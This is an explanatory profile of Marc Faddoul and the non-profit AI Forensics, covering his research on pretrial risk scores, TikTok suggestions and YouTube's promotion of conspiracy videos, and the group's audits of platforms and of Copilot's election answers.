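# Marc Faddoul: from algorithm research at UC Berkeley to director of AI Forensics

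## Who is Marc Faddoul, and how did he come to study algorithms?

Marc Faddoul is a technologist based in France who investigates the software that determines what people see online. He directs AI Forensics, a European non-profit that tests social media feeds and chatbots from outside the companies that run them, without waiting for permission. AI Forensics says he founded it in 2021 with the privacy activist Claudio Agosti. Faddoul has testified before the French Senate and the European Parliament. According to IMS Luxembourg's 2024 speaker biography, *Marc Faddoul*, he also regularly advises regulators, including expert committees of the European Commission and the French media authority Arcom.

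Most of his work concerns recommender systems, which are software that chooses and ranks the items a user sees, such as the next video on YouTube. They learn from behaviour. When someone watches a video to the end, or swipes it away after two seconds, the system records a sign of interest or boredom and adjusts what comes next. The French Senate's *Comptes rendus des auditions de la commission d'enquête « La tactique TikTok »* (2023) include Faddoul's estimate, given to senators that March, that YouTube used to gather about ten such signals an hour from a viewer, while TikTok, which shows one short video at a time, gathers several hundred and sometimes close to a thousand. He also told them that public debate focuses on moderation, meaning which posts a platform deletes, although the ranking of everything else has far more influence.

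Outsiders like Faddoul can rarely inspect that ranking directly, so they run algorithmic audits, which are systematic tests of how an algorithm behaves. They collect evidence in three main ways. Scraping means automatically collecting content from the pages or app screens that users see. A sock-puppet account is a test account or automated browser that imitates a user, so that researchers can record what the platform shows it. In data donation, real users voluntarily give researchers a record of what a platform showed them. Faddoul and AI Forensics call all three methods adversarial data collection because they do not depend on the platform's cooperation.

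Agosti (2023), in *Tracking Exposed Evolution*, gives one reason from his earlier project for not relying on platforms to supply data. His team compared the recommendations in YouTube's official data feed with those on users' screens and found that only a small number matched. Agosti concedes that independent collection is also limited, by how many people are willing to install a browser extension or how many test accounts a small team can manage.

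The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has since required very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the systemic risks they create, with the European Commission as the main enforcer. It also gives researchers another way to get data, by obliging platforms to share some with them. Faddoul welcomed this before the French Senate, but he expected auditors to still need their own data, if only to check that what the platforms provide is reliable.

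### Education and first jobs

Faddoul trained as a computer scientist. He told the podcast host Dan Fichter that he studied engineering in France but soon grew more interested in how technology affects society than in building it, so he went to the School of Information at the University of California, Berkeley.

The details of Faddoul's education are less certain. Expert Institute's *Mr. Marc Faddoul, MS*, an automatically generated entry in a commercial directory of expert witnesses, lists a bachelor's degree from Télécom SudParis, a master's in data science from EURECOM and a master's in policy and technology from Berkeley. Humantic AI's *Marc Faddoul*, also automatically generated, instead lists Télécom Paris, a different school, from 2013 to 2016, followed by Berkeley from 2017 to 2019. His time at Berkeley is well established, since his own papers name its School of Information. Both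 profiles also list later affiliations with Berkeley's School of Law and with CITRIS, a University of California technology institute. Humantic AI dates both affiliations from 2020 to 2023 and specifies that the law school position was at its Human Rights Center.

A conference biography, Nordiske Mediedager's *Marc Faddoul*, also lists research at Facebook AI and at two start-ups, Bloom and Jalgos, and describes his career as a move from building algorithms to analysing their impact. Agosti describes it the same way. The two stages may have overlapped, however. Humantic AI lists him as an external research scientist at Facebook AI from October 2019 to September 2020, after his Berkeley degree and while he was publishing criticism of platforms. Neither start-up job is dated.

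His first solo paper, *Which Factors Impact Engagement on News Articles on Facebook?* (Faddoul, 2019), shows the shift under way. It began as the final project for a Berkeley course on natural language processing. Faddoul collected about 20,000 posts by 14 large English-language news outlets in November 2017 and asked why some drew more reactions than others. A popular outlet covering a dramatic event will always do well, so he had to remove both effects. To adjust for the outlet's popularity, he divided each post's reactions by that outlet's average. To adjust for the event, he wrote a program that grouped posts when they appeared close together in time and shared distinctive words. He accepted that it could place only a little over 30% of the posts in order to keep the groups clean.

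Publishing first made no measurable difference, but format did. On the same event, video posts beat other posts by 0.64 on a scale where 1 is the outlet's average post, and the 33 most popular posts in the collection were all videos. He then asked whether users prefer video or whether Facebook's ranking favours it, since a video keeps people on the site and a link to an article sends them away. He could not tell from his data, and wrote that he had left too many variables uncontrolled for a solid conclusion. He had the same difficulty separating a platform's choices from its users' choices when he later looked at TikTok.

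### A risk score for judges

At Berkeley, Faddoul also studied an algorithm with more at stake for the people it scores, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which helps judges in San Francisco and elsewhere decide whether to jail a defendant before trial. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a philanthropy, developed it. The subject became urgent in August 2018, when California passed Senate Bill 10 (SB10), which was to abolish cash bail and make counties use a validated risk tool. The state's Judicial Council worried that only the PSA would qualify. For their paper on the PSA, *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool*, Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee (2020) interviewed a San Francisco deputy public defender, a policy director at the civil liberties group ACLU, two people with past convictions, and the computer scientist Hany Farid, who later wrote a study of YouTube conspiracy videos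 with Faddoul.

Court staff enter nine facts into the PSA:

- age at the current arrest
- whether the current offence is violent
- whether other charges were pending
- prior misdemeanour convictions
- prior felony convictions
- prior violent convictions
- failures to appear in court in the past two years
- older failures to appear
- any earlier sentence to incarceration

Each fact adds a fixed number of points, based on about 1.5 million past cases. The totals give separate predictions of whether the defendant will fail to appear in court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. The calculation doesn't use race, income or postcode, and nobody has to interview the defendant.

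The paper reports that the tool had real benefits. San Francisco's public defender's office said the city was releasing more people because of it. But the paper also found trade-offs. A judge working without the tool can consider anything relevant and has to justify the decision, though bail hurts the poor most and personal bias hurts minorities most. The PSA is quick and consistent, but it narrows the judge's discretion: according to the same office, judges followed its "do not release" recommendations more than 90% of the time. Its simple weights make the score easy to explain but also crude. A defendant arrested the day before turning 23 gets two more points for new criminal activity than one arrested a few days later. The foundation publishes the weights but withholds the data and the statistical model that produced them.

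Fairness was the hardest conflict. In data from Kentucky, the PSA was roughly calibrated by race, so a given score meant about the same real risk for black and white defendants. But calibration does not equalise error rates. If one group has a higher average rate of missed court dates or rearrests, perhaps because of how police and courts have treated it, a calibrated tool will put more of that group in the high-risk band, including more people who would have come to court and not been rearrested. So a black defendant who intends to comply is more likely to get a high score than a white defendant with the same intention. No choice of weights removes this disparity while the underlying rates differ, unless the tool predicts perfectly.

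Faddoul and colleagues proposed that the foundation publish the PSA's model and anonymised data, state which kind of fairness it had chosen, include race and gender where the law allows, report confidence intervals, smooth out the age threshold, and drop the overrides that trigger an automatic "do not release" for charges such as murder. They also sketched a replacement, the Handoff Tree, which sorts past defendants into groups using questions about factors such as age and earlier failures to appear. The tree makes a prediction, with an error rate, only for groups in which nearly everyone behaved alike. Other cases go to the judge, who can ask why the defendant missed court last time. They illustrated the design with a toy example but did not train it on court records.

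They also didn't expect it to predict much better, because the events are rare. Among Kentucky defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for failing to appear, 26% failed to appear. Among those with the same score for new violent crime, 3% committed one. Jailing everyone with such a score would mostly detain people who would have done nothing wrong if released.

The paper concludes that releasing everybody would easily outperform the PSA, but it bases this on two figures that measure different things: the tool's 64% "predictive utility" and the 85% accuracy of blanket release. The 64% is the chance that the tool ranks a defendant who failed to appear above one who did appear, and a rule that treats everyone alike would score 50% on that measure. The figures for high-scoring defendants support the argument better, although they too cover only people whom a judge had released, who may have been safer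 than those kept in jail. The paper acknowledges this gap, which no redesign can fill because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done outside.

Other limits come from record-keeping and politics. Court data don't distinguish defendants who flee from those who can't get to court, who may need only a bus ticket. Somebody still has to decide how many harmless people a society will jail to prevent one missed hearing or one crime.

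SB10 never took effect. The bail industry backed a petition for a referendum, which put the law on hold, and California's voters rejected it in November 2020 by voting down Proposition 25. Counties could still use risk tools, so the paper's questions remained relevant.

### Look-alikes on TikTok

Early in 2020, while searching TikTok for disinformation, Faddoul noticed that after a user followed an account, the app suggested similar accounts, and the people it suggested tended to look like the person just followed, down to ethnicity and hair colour. He found the same pattern when he tried again with a fresh account. On Twitter he described the results as "face-based" filter bubbles. A filter bubble forms when a recommender system keeps showing a user more of what they have already watched or, in this case, followed. Burke, in *Is TikTok's algorithm actually pretty racist?*, quotes further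 posts in which Faddoul wrote that TikTok also matched on age, body type and visible disability.

Reporters at BuzzFeed News repeated the exercise with a new account. Following a woman in a hijab brought up other women in hijabs, and following a black woman brought up other black women. Faddoul first guessed that TikTok was analysing profile photos. The company denied this, and a spokesperson said it had been unable to reproduce similar results. The spokesperson said the suggestions come from collaborative filtering, which means that if people who follow account A also tend to follow account B, the app offers B to anyone who follows A. Some of the reporters' results fit this explanation better than face-matching. When they followed the star Addison Rae, TikTok suggested other members of her creator collective, the Hype House, rather than people who looked like her.

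Faddoul accepted that collaborative filtering could produce the pattern, but argued that the harm might be the same. Suppose the most popular creators are white and their followers mostly follow other white creators. The app then suggests more white creators, who gain followers and become more likely to be suggested to the next user. Creators from a minority find it harder to gain a following, even if the code never refers to race.

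That loop is plausible, but his test did not measure it or show what caused the look-alikes. Photo analysis and collaborative filtering would both produce similar faces in the list. Using a fresh account rules out the user's own history as an explanation but does not distinguish between the other two. One way to do that would be to change an account's photo while its followers stayed the same and see whether the suggestions changed. He had also tried only a handful of accounts and judged resemblance by eye. He told BuzzFeed News that his evidence was anecdotal and called for further investigation, though his tweets had been much more confident.

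### Moderation during the pandemic

When COVID-19 sent content moderators home in 2020, the large platforms gave much of their work to software. Faddoul, then a Berkeley researcher, wrote in *COVID-19 is triggering a massive experiment in algorithmic content moderation*, an article for the Washington think tank Brookings, that this was a forced test of how well machines can police speech. His early assessment was that platforms were mostly managing to promote authoritative sources over disinformation, and that software was good at catching simple claims that spread across borders, such as garlic killing the virus. Software did worse with posts that made sense only in their local context and with languages that had little training data. The remaining reviewers had more appeals than they could handle, and platforms were reserving them for some regions at the expense of others.

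He also doubted that platforms could stay neutral once politicians took up medical claims. Twitter had removed posts by Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, about the drug hydroxychloroquine, but had not yet done the same to Donald Trump, who had also promoted it. Faddoul concluded that platforms would still need human moderators and should share the work more widely, in what he called a participatory and decentralised model. The article gives no details of how this would work.

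Events soon supported his view that automation has limits. YouTube took down more than 11 million videos between April and June 2020, then a record, and told the Financial Times in September that it was returning decisions to human reviewers because its filters had removed too many videos that broke no rules. His concern about the neglect of other countries also gained support in 2021, when the New York Times reported that, according to internal documents, Facebook assigned 87% of its budget for classifying misinformation to the United States. Facebook objected that the figure left out its outside fact-checkers. His claim that contextual understanding is "out of reach for a machine" fit the classifiers of 2020 but holds up less well now, because today's language models handle context far better.

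## What did his YouTube study with Guillaume Chaslot and Hany Farid find?

In March 2020 Faddoul, then at Berkeley, published *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* with Guillaume Chaslot and Hany Farid. They tested YouTube's claim that its recommendations were leading people to watch far fewer conspiracy videos and similar material, for which the company had not released the data. They found that YouTube was recommending conspiracy videos much less than in late 2018, but the decline was uneven and had already partly reversed.

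Guillaume Chaslot is a former Google engineer who helped develop YouTube's recommender system and later built AlgoTransparency, a website that tracks which videos the system promotes. Hany Farid is the Berkeley computer science professor whom Faddoul had interviewed for his paper on pretrial risk scores. Chaslot had been doing similar work for years. According to The Markup, he found on the eve of the 2016 US election that more than 80% of recommended videos favoured Trump, whether the search was for Trump or Clinton.

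YouTube had announced in January 2019 that it would begin recommending less "borderline content", which comes close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were phony miracle cures, flat-earth claims and falsehoods about 9/11. The videos would stay on the site and in search results. Chaslot first called the change a "historic victory", but in an interview for *YouTube unleashed a conspiracy theory boom. Can it be contained?* he said it might be a "PR stunt", partly because people could still find the videos by searching or subscribing.

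In June 2019, YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* put the fall in views from recommendations at over 50% in the United States. That December, YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* gave a figure of 70%, but this measured watch time instead of views and covered only recommendations from channels to which the viewer did not subscribe.

### Collecting the recommendations

The study covered only YouTube's "watch-next" algorithm, which picks the video that plays automatically after the current one. To choose starting channels, the team took 250 of the most-subscribed English-language channels, opened the latest video on each and noted the next 20 recommendations. They added the most frequently recommended channel that was not yet on the list, and repeated the process until they had 12,000 channels. A clustering program then sorted these into groups, and the team kept the group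 of 1,103 news and information channels, such as the BBC, CNN and Fox News. They added 43 similar channels by hand, for a total of 1,146. By the end, 1,080 were left, because some channels had closed or stopped posting.

From October 2018 to February 2020, their software opened the latest video on each channel daily and recorded the first 20 watch-next recommendations, roughly 22,000 a day. It used US internet addresses and no identifying cookie, so YouTube had no viewing history to base its suggestions on. The team kept only the 1,000 videos recommended most often each day. In all, they analysed more than 8 million recommendations.

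### Recognising a conspiracy video

Nobody could watch that many videos, so the team trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones. They began with 200 conspiracy videos from a book on the subject and from forums on 4chan and Reddit, plus 200 ordinary ones. They then added videos the classifier had obviously mislabelled, ending with 542 conspiratorial and 568 other examples. They looked for videos whose main thesis explains events as secret plots by powerful forces, goes against the scientific consensus, relies on supposedly privileged information instead of evidence, and can't be disproved.

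The classifier used four kinds of text, with these weights:

- **Comments (52%):** the wording of the top 200 comments
- **Snippet (22%):** the title, description and tags
- **Transcript (14%):** the words spoken in the video
- **Comment tone (12%):** ratings of the comments by Perspective, a Google tool that scores text for toxicity, threats, profanity and similar traits

For the first three, the program learned which words distinguish conspiracy videos. In the comments, "Illuminati", "hoax" and "they" were strong signs. A final formula combined the four results into a score between 0 and 1, with viewers' comments and their tone making up 64% of the weight.

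To check the scores, the team labelled 340 other videos by hand. The scores worked well as probabilities: about 70% of the videos that scored 0.7 were conspiratorial. With 0.5 as the cut-off, precision was 78%, meaning that 78 of every 100 videos the program flagged really were conspiratorial. Recall was 86%, meaning that it caught 86 of every 100 conspiracy videos in the test. The F1 score combines the two and falls sharply if either is poor:

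F1 = 2 × (0.78 × 0.86) ÷ (0.78 + 0.86) = 1.3416 ÷ 1.64 ≈ 0.82

The classifier probably misses a larger share of conspiratorial videos than this test suggests. The team picked the 340 videos so that their scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, whereas most videos on news channels would presumably score low. Even if only a small fraction of those low-scoring videos were conspiratorial, the classifier would miss many of them.

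To allow for mistakes, the team weighted each recommendation by the video's score and ignored videos below the cut-off. Fifty recommendations of a video that scored 0.8 counted as 50 × 0.8 = 40 conspiratorial recommendations. Fifty recommendations of videos that scored 0.4 counted as zero, although by the same logic about 20 of them would be conspiratorial. The method therefore corrects for false alarms but not for misses, and the team considered its totals conservative.

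They divided the total by the number of all recommendations to get what they called the raw frequency. They also calculated a weighted frequency, which counts recommendations beside popular videos more heavily because more people see those recommendations.

### A fall, then a partial rebound

The raw frequency peaked at almost 10% at the end of 2018, and the weighted frequency at about 6%. Both then fell, steadily from April 2019. The raw frequency briefly fell to 3% in early June, around the time YouTube announced its 50% cut, then rose again. The weighted frequency was lowest in May and climbed steadily afterwards. By early 2020 it was only 40% below its level at the time of the January 2019 announcement.

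Some of the press missed these details. Gizmodo's *YouTube's Plan to Stop Recommending Conspiracy Theory Videos Is Actually Working* told readers that conspiracy theories were 40% less likely to appear in their recommendations, though the figure applied only to the weighted measure for visitors without a viewing history. WIRED's *YouTube's Plot to Silence Conspiracy Theories* described the 40% as a drop from the 2018 peak instead of from the announcement.

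YouTube's 70% and the study's 40% can both be right, because YouTube counted the time people spent watching and the researchers counted what the site recommended to an anonymous visitor. Watch time could fall more than recommendations if, for instance, YouTube moved the videos down the list and fewer people clicked on them.

The study has no data from before October 2018, so it can't show whether the peak was unusual or how much of it would have faded by itself. But some of the changes were too abrupt to be a natural decline. A New York Times report on the study, which the NZ Herald reprinted, describes a video about whether Emmanuel Macron was the Antichrist. YouTube recommended it 764 times in December 2018 and January 2019, and then stopped.

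Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid offered three possible explanations for the rebound: creators had learned to get around the system, YouTube was replacing manual decisions with automatic ones, or it had relaxed its criteria because users were unhappy or less engaged. They could not tell from outside the company which was right.

### What YouTube kept recommending

Three topics accounted for most of the conspiratorial material:

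| Topic | Share of conspiratorial recommendations | Share of conspiratorial videos |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative science and history | 51.7% | 28.7% |
| Prophecies and online cults | 19.1% | 14.9% |
| Political conspiracies, including QAnon | 12.6% | 25.9% |

Videos about alternative science and history included claims that aliens built the pyramids and that climate change is a hoax. These videos got far more recommendations than would be proportional to their number, while political conspiracy videos got far fewer.

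The team found that YouTube rarely promoted conspiracy videos on the three subjects it had named in January 2019, and never promoted conspiracy theories about the new coronavirus, although the site hosted many such videos. They concluded that YouTube could suppress a topic when it wanted to, so the conspiracy theories it still promoted were more a matter of policy than technology. Farid told the New York Times, "They use the word 'can't' when they mean 'won't.'" Faddoul told TechNewsWorld that platforms want to look neutral, partly because conservatives accuse them of bias, and that the more a platform picks what to promote, the closer it comes to being an editor. He wanted these decisions made through a public process that included people from outside YouTube.

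The selection seemed to work mainly by channel. Before April 2019, ten channels, including those of X22Report and David Icke, accounted for more than 20% of all conspiratorial recommendations. Afterwards they accounted for less than 0.5%, effectively a ban from the default recommendations. Meanwhile, the combined share of Fox News, Science Channel, London Real, The Nimitz Encounters and After Skool rose from under 0.5% to 25%. These are shares of a smaller total, but even if the total had halved, recommendations of these five channels would have increased at least 25-fold.

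Faddoul and colleagues suspected that most of these rising channels, which mixed legitimate videos with conspiracies, were on some kind of approved list. YouTube's December post names Fox News among the "authoritative" sources it prioritizes. That could explain why Fox News rose, but less obviously why The Nimitz Encounters did. The classifier may also have contributed. It relied heavily on comments, so a channel's score could rise when its audience started talking about conspiracies, even if its videos stayed the same.

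The study also measured the filter bubble around conspiracy videos. The higher a starting video's conspiracy score, the larger the share of conspiratorial videos among the recommendations beside it. This link was strongest between October 2018 and January 2019, then weakened roughly in step with the overall fall in conspiratorial recommendations. The team accepted that YouTube, overall, no longer recommended videos more conspiratorial than the one just watched. Their evidence showed single clicks leading to similar videos rather than to more extreme ones.

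### YouTube's objections and the study's limits

YouTube spokesman Farshad Shadloo said that most people don't use YouTube logged out and that the choice of channels was subjective. He repeated the 70% figure and said the company had made more than 30 changes in a year. Mozilla's *Congratulations, YouTube, now show your work*, which lists the company's replies to outside researchers, records similar objections that YouTube made to Chaslot's AlgoTransparency in October 2019. YouTube also complained that AlgoTransparency counted every recommendation equally, however far down the list it appeared. The Berkeley study did the same with its first 20 recommendations.

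The study's reliance on logged-out visits is a serious limitation, which Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid acknowledged. They expected people with a history of watching conspiracy videos to see more of them, and they couldn't tell whether personalised recommendations had improved at the same pace as logged-out ones. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who reviewed the study for the New York Times, thought its method was valid for tracking the rate of conspiracy recommendations over time, even without logging in. But he said it could not show how the recommendations affected users.

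The study had other weaknesses. Deciding what counts as a conspiracy theory is partly subjective, and the classifier sometimes mistook videos debunking conspiracies for conspiracy videos. The data excluded videos that had comments turned off or disappeared before the team could analyse them, and conspiracy videos are more likely than average to be among these. The results also cover only one country and a list built from English-language channels. Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* points out that platforms change their algorithms often, so the percentages describe what YouTube recommended from 2018 to early 2020, not what it recommends now.

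### Do the recommendations radicalise people?

Two months earlier, Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019) had reached a much more favourable verdict on YouTube in *Algorithmic Extremism*, a paper with a similar design. They sorted 816 political channels into categories and scraped the recommendations shown to an anonymous visitor. Most recommendations led towards mainstream outlets, and almost none led to conspiracy or white identitarian channels. They concluded that YouTube "actively discourages" people from visiting extremist content. Tubefilter (2019) reported that Ledwich went further on Twitter, crediting the algorithm with a "deradicalizing influence".

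Narayanan objected that a study without personalised recommendations couldn't support such a conclusion. In *A critique of "Algorithmic Extremism"*, McCann made the narrower complaint that the findings, though useful, apply only to viewers who are new to the site. Ledwich and Zaitsev doubted that YouTube would treat logged-in users very differently. According to Quartz's *It's hard to know if YouTube's algorithm promotes radicalization*, they also cited conspiracy theorists' complaints that the algorithm was sending their traffic to Fox News.

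Faddoul and his co-authors cited Ledwich and Zaitsev's study and disputed it, writing that the decline in recommendations did not make radicalisation on YouTube "obsolete nor fictional". The two data sets agree more than the dispute suggests, since both show specialist conspiracy channels losing recommendations and Fox News gaining them. The studies differ largely because Ledwich and Zaitsev labelled whole channels, so any recommendation of Fox News counted as mainstream, whereas the Berkeley team scored each video and could count some of the same recommendations as conspiratorial. Both teams worked logged out, so neither could show what happens to a regular user.

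Later researchers tracked what real people watched. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube videos* (2022) followed viewing in the United States in 2020 and found that people who already held resentful views on gender and race were seeking out extremist channels. Thought Shrapnel's *An end to rabbit hole radicalization?* (2023) reports that 6% of 1,181 people watched extremist videos, and most of those viewers had subscribed to extremist channels. This is good evidence against mass conversion by algorithm in 2020, but it doesn't show what happened in 2018, when the Berkeley team recorded its peak and YouTube had not yet made its changes.

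Tracking what people click on also doesn't show what they would have watched without recommendations. To estimate this, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used the viewing histories of 125 real users from 2021 and 2022, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each user, four logged-in bots watched the same 60 videos, so that they all had the same history on YouTube. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real user had watched. The other three followed recommendations, with one choosing the top suggestion, one a random video from the sidebar and one a random video from the homepage.

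On average, the bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real user had chosen, and the gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers. When a bot switched from far-right to moderate videos, far-right suggestions almost vanished from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though they lasted longer on the homepage. The recommender system therefore appeared to moderate people's viewing. But the real users' histories may already have included clicks on earlier recommendations, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate their own taste. The experiment also scored videos for partisanship, which would miss much of what Faddoul's team had found, because a video about aliens and pyramids, for example, need not lean left or right.

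Other audits of personalised recommendations were less reassuring. *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* found that YouTube promoted extreme material after an account had interacted with far-right videos, while Reddit and Gab did not respond similarly to comparable activity. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues used 100,000 sock-puppet accounts in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. According to UC Davis' summary, recommendations mostly matched an account's ideology, and for right-leaning accounts they often came from channels that promote extremism or conspiracy theories. This is compatible with the bot experiment, because a right-leaning user's recommendations can include such channels and still be milder than what that user would pick. A researcher named Ribeiro warned in Tech Policy Press'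 *New study suggests rightwing bias in YouTube recommendation algorithm* that sock puppets lack real viewing histories and, unlike people, follow recommendations blindly.

More recent work has not produced a simple answer. In *'I think youtube's turning me into a flat earther'*, Matthias, Benn and Harkin (2025) interviewed four former conspiracy theorists, for whom YouTube videos had been one of the main routes into conspiracy theories. Such a small sample shows that this can happen but not how often. *Polarisation, filter bubbles and radicalisation on YouTube*, a 2025 literature review summarised by Inderscience (2025), recommends studying algorithms, user behaviour and economic incentives together. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation of Extreme Ideologies* (2026) similarly treats extremism as the product of what audiences want and what creators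 make, both influenced by the platform's incentives.

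## How did he come to lead AI Forensics, and what does it do?

After the YouTube study, Faddoul joined Tracking Exposed, the project that became AI Forensics. Claudio Agosti had started it in 2016 with help from Italian hacktivists. Agosti had been a privacy activist since 2000 and at first worried mainly about government surveillance. By the time he started the project, he saw platforms' algorithms as a kind of social policy that the public should be able to inspect.

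His group wrote free software that recorded what Facebook showed people, starting with elections in France and Italy. In one investigation, it found that Facebook was putting articles from La Repubblica, a centre-left Italian newspaper, into people's feeds regardless of their politics. Agosti took this as evidence of a secret list of trusted news outlets. In a 2021 book, the journalists Sheera Frenkel and Cecilia Kang describe a hidden quality score that Facebook gave to publishers, and Agosti believes this confirmed his explanation. The book makes it more plausible, but the passage he quotes is about a US election, not Italian feeds.

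A European Research Council grant in 2018 let Agosti hire a team and train other researchers, about 250 of them by 2023. Yet publishing evidence did little to change the platforms, so the group turned to the courts as well. It won funding for cases against two large platforms, but after two years the cases had produced no results. By the time the group had documented one violation, the platform had moved on to another.

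### Replacing YouTube's recommendations

Faddoul arrived around the time the group was starting to build alternatives. He and Agosti agreed that outsiders should investigate recommender systems and offer people something better, without the platforms' permission.

The result was YouChoose, a tool that replaced the recommendations its users saw on YouTube with ones chosen by each video's creator. The writer Cory Doctorow, of the digital rights group EFF, praised it as an example of adversarial interoperability, which means making a product work with another company's service without that company's consent.

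YouChoose never became a product for the general public. Agosti explains that the group was good at software and research but not at marketing, and had underestimated how hard it would be to get the tool to users. The design made this harder because creators, who chose the recommendations, and viewers each had little reason to take part until many of the other group did. Researchers from Berkeley and MIT did use the tool in an experiment with several hundred participants on how personalised recommendations affect what people watch.

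### TikTok in Russia

The group still had plenty of evidence about platforms and decided to release its findings through the international press, with advice from the communications consultant Louise Doherty. Russia invaded Ukraine at about the same time. TikTok was one of the last big platforms still operating in Russia, so the team examined what it showed people there and published three reports in 2022.

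TikTok had suspended new uploads from Russia in March of that year, but some accounts used a loophole to keep posting videos supporting the war. According to a profile by the Mozilla Foundation, which has funded the group's work, the earlier reports examined how TikTok's moderation and recommendations had fuelled pro-war propaganda. The last report found that TikTok's For You feed, the stream of videos the app picks for each user, was promoting material that otherwise appeared to be banned. The team called this "shadow-promotion", after shadow-banning, in which a platform hides a user's posts from everyone else without telling the user.

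The Washington Post, the Wall Street Journal, the Guardian and Le Monde covered the work. Agosti writes that over six months TikTok had to change or clarify its content policy after each report. Six US senators also wrote to TikTok's chief executive, asking him to explain and fix the company's policies.

Agosti and the Mozilla Foundation go further and credit the reports with helping to bring about the March 2023 congressional hearing on TikTok. The senators' letter resulted directly from the research, but the hearing is harder to attribute to it. Members of Congress spent much of the hearing on TikTok's Chinese ownership, data security and children's safety, which had worried them for other reasons.

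### A new name and a narrower job

Agosti concluded from these years that press coverage had got platforms to act faster than lawsuits had, and that the group had taken on too many kinds of work at once. AI Forensics would therefore concentrate on audits and leave litigation to specialists, but give them evidence and technical help.

The organisation gives 2021 as its founding date, although Tracking Exposed closed only at the beginning of 2023 and completed the move to AI Forensics that May. Agosti writes in his acknowledgements that the project was a hacktivist experiment until 2018 and an academic tool until 2021, and then started moving towards becoming a non-governmental organisation. The founders probably began the new organisation in 2021 but kept publishing under the old name, as they did with the TikTok reports, until the 2023 rebranding.

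Accounts also differ on who the founders were. NGI's *Digital detectives* (2024), a profile by an EU technology programme, names Agosti and Faddoul. AI Forensics' *About Us* page adds Salvatore Romano, who was head of research at Tracking Exposed and now has the same job at AI Forensics. Agosti now advises on strategy.

As director, Faddoul sets the organisation's plans and represents it to the press and regulators. His letter in AI Forensics' *Annual Report 2023* (2024) describes a good year with one serious problem: the largest funder suddenly changed its funding model, leaving a budget gap. Open Society Foundations, Luminate and the Limelight Foundation stepped in quickly enough for work to continue. The team nearly doubled that year and the annual budget rose by 50%. Grants and philanthropy provided 82% of the money, and contracts provided 18%. The report does not give the total in euros.

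The organisation is based in Paris, with staff across Europe, and its website now lists 14 people. The three foundations that filled the gap were still providing its core grants in January 2026. The site also shows the logos of Mozilla, Civitates and the Dutch fund SIDN, among others.

AI Forensics depends on foundations, which puts its funding at risk if one of them changes course again, and public money has not removed that risk. Faddoul told the journalist Anna Ströbele Romero, in *We can have retaliation against us*, that regulators sometimes pay AI Forensics for work they request and sometimes do not. He said that much EU research funding goes to three-year projects with ten or more partners, which suits the organisation badly because nobody can predict which problem will matter most in three years. Contracts with regulators could also raise questions about its independence, since some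 of its clients use its findings against the companies it studies. AI Forensics stresses its independence from the platforms.

### An audit from start to finish

One of the organisation's best-known audits tested Microsoft Copilot, which was still called Bing Chat when the work began. Copilot answered questions by searching the web and having a large language model summarise the results, with links to sources. AI Forensics wanted to know whether voters could rely on it for information about the October 2023 elections in Switzerland and the German states of Bavaria and Hesse. AI Forensics ran the audit with AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit based in Berlin and Zurich that studies automated decision-making.

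In an AI Forensics audit, researchers first set the test conditions, such as what the automated user will do, when, and which country it will appear to be in. For Copilot, they ran automated browsers, designed to avoid any personalisation, from several places in Switzerland and Germany. The browsers asked the chatbot election questions at different times so that the team could compare answers by place and date.

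Another program then extracted the main text of each answer from the page. The two organisations could not use software to check whether an answer about a local candidate was right, so their staff checked the answers with a network of experts who knew the elections.

They found factual errors in one third of the answers. AI Forensics calls the study the first adversarial audit of a search engine powered by a language model. The Washington Post and Wired reported the findings, and the European Commission cited the study in draft guidelines on protecting elections. Microsoft said it was working on the problems before the 2024 elections and advised people to check the sources behind Copilot's answers.

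The one-third figure comes from a 2023 product's answers to questions the researchers chose. It can't be read as the error rate of today's chatbots, and it doesn't measure how often real voters got a wrong answer in 2023, which would depend on what they asked. The finding did show that links to sources did not guarantee accuracy, at a time when Microsoft was presenting the chatbot as a way to search the web.

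AI Forensics used the same infrastructure to study YouTube and TikTok. In 2023 it added direct support for mobile phones, because most people use these services on phones and the apps can behave differently from the websites. It also built separate scrapers for online shops and video sites. With the research group CheckFirst, it mapped recommendations linking about 60,000 books in Amazon's French and Belgian stores and found misleading search results, "book bubbles" and suggestions of sexually explicit titles. It also contributed to an Amnesty International-led study of TikTok and teenagers' mental health in Kenya, the Philippines and the United States.

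### Why not use the platforms' own data?

AI Forensics sometimes uses official data, including data it gets through the DSA, but its 2023 report gives two reasons for not relying on it. Official data feeds leave out the details needed to study how recommendations change in response to a user. Researchers also have less assurance that the data is accurate than when they record what appears on the screen, a concern that goes back to Agosti's earlier comparison of YouTube's data feed with its website.

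According to IT-Online, the European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for failings that included giving researchers too little official access to data.

Faddoul told the Mozilla Foundation that platforms can mistake automated accounts for trolls and block them, so researchers constantly have to find ways around this. An automated account also shows only what a platform offers to one invented user. Only the company can count how many real people saw the same thing, which is a good reason to want both kinds of data.

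### Grok's sexualised images

AI Forensics used scraping instead of test accounts for its most widely noticed investigation, into Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok is built into X, where anyone could tag it under another person's post and ask it to alter that person's photo. Its reply, including the picture, was public by default. In December 2025, more and more users were asking it to undress people, mostly women.

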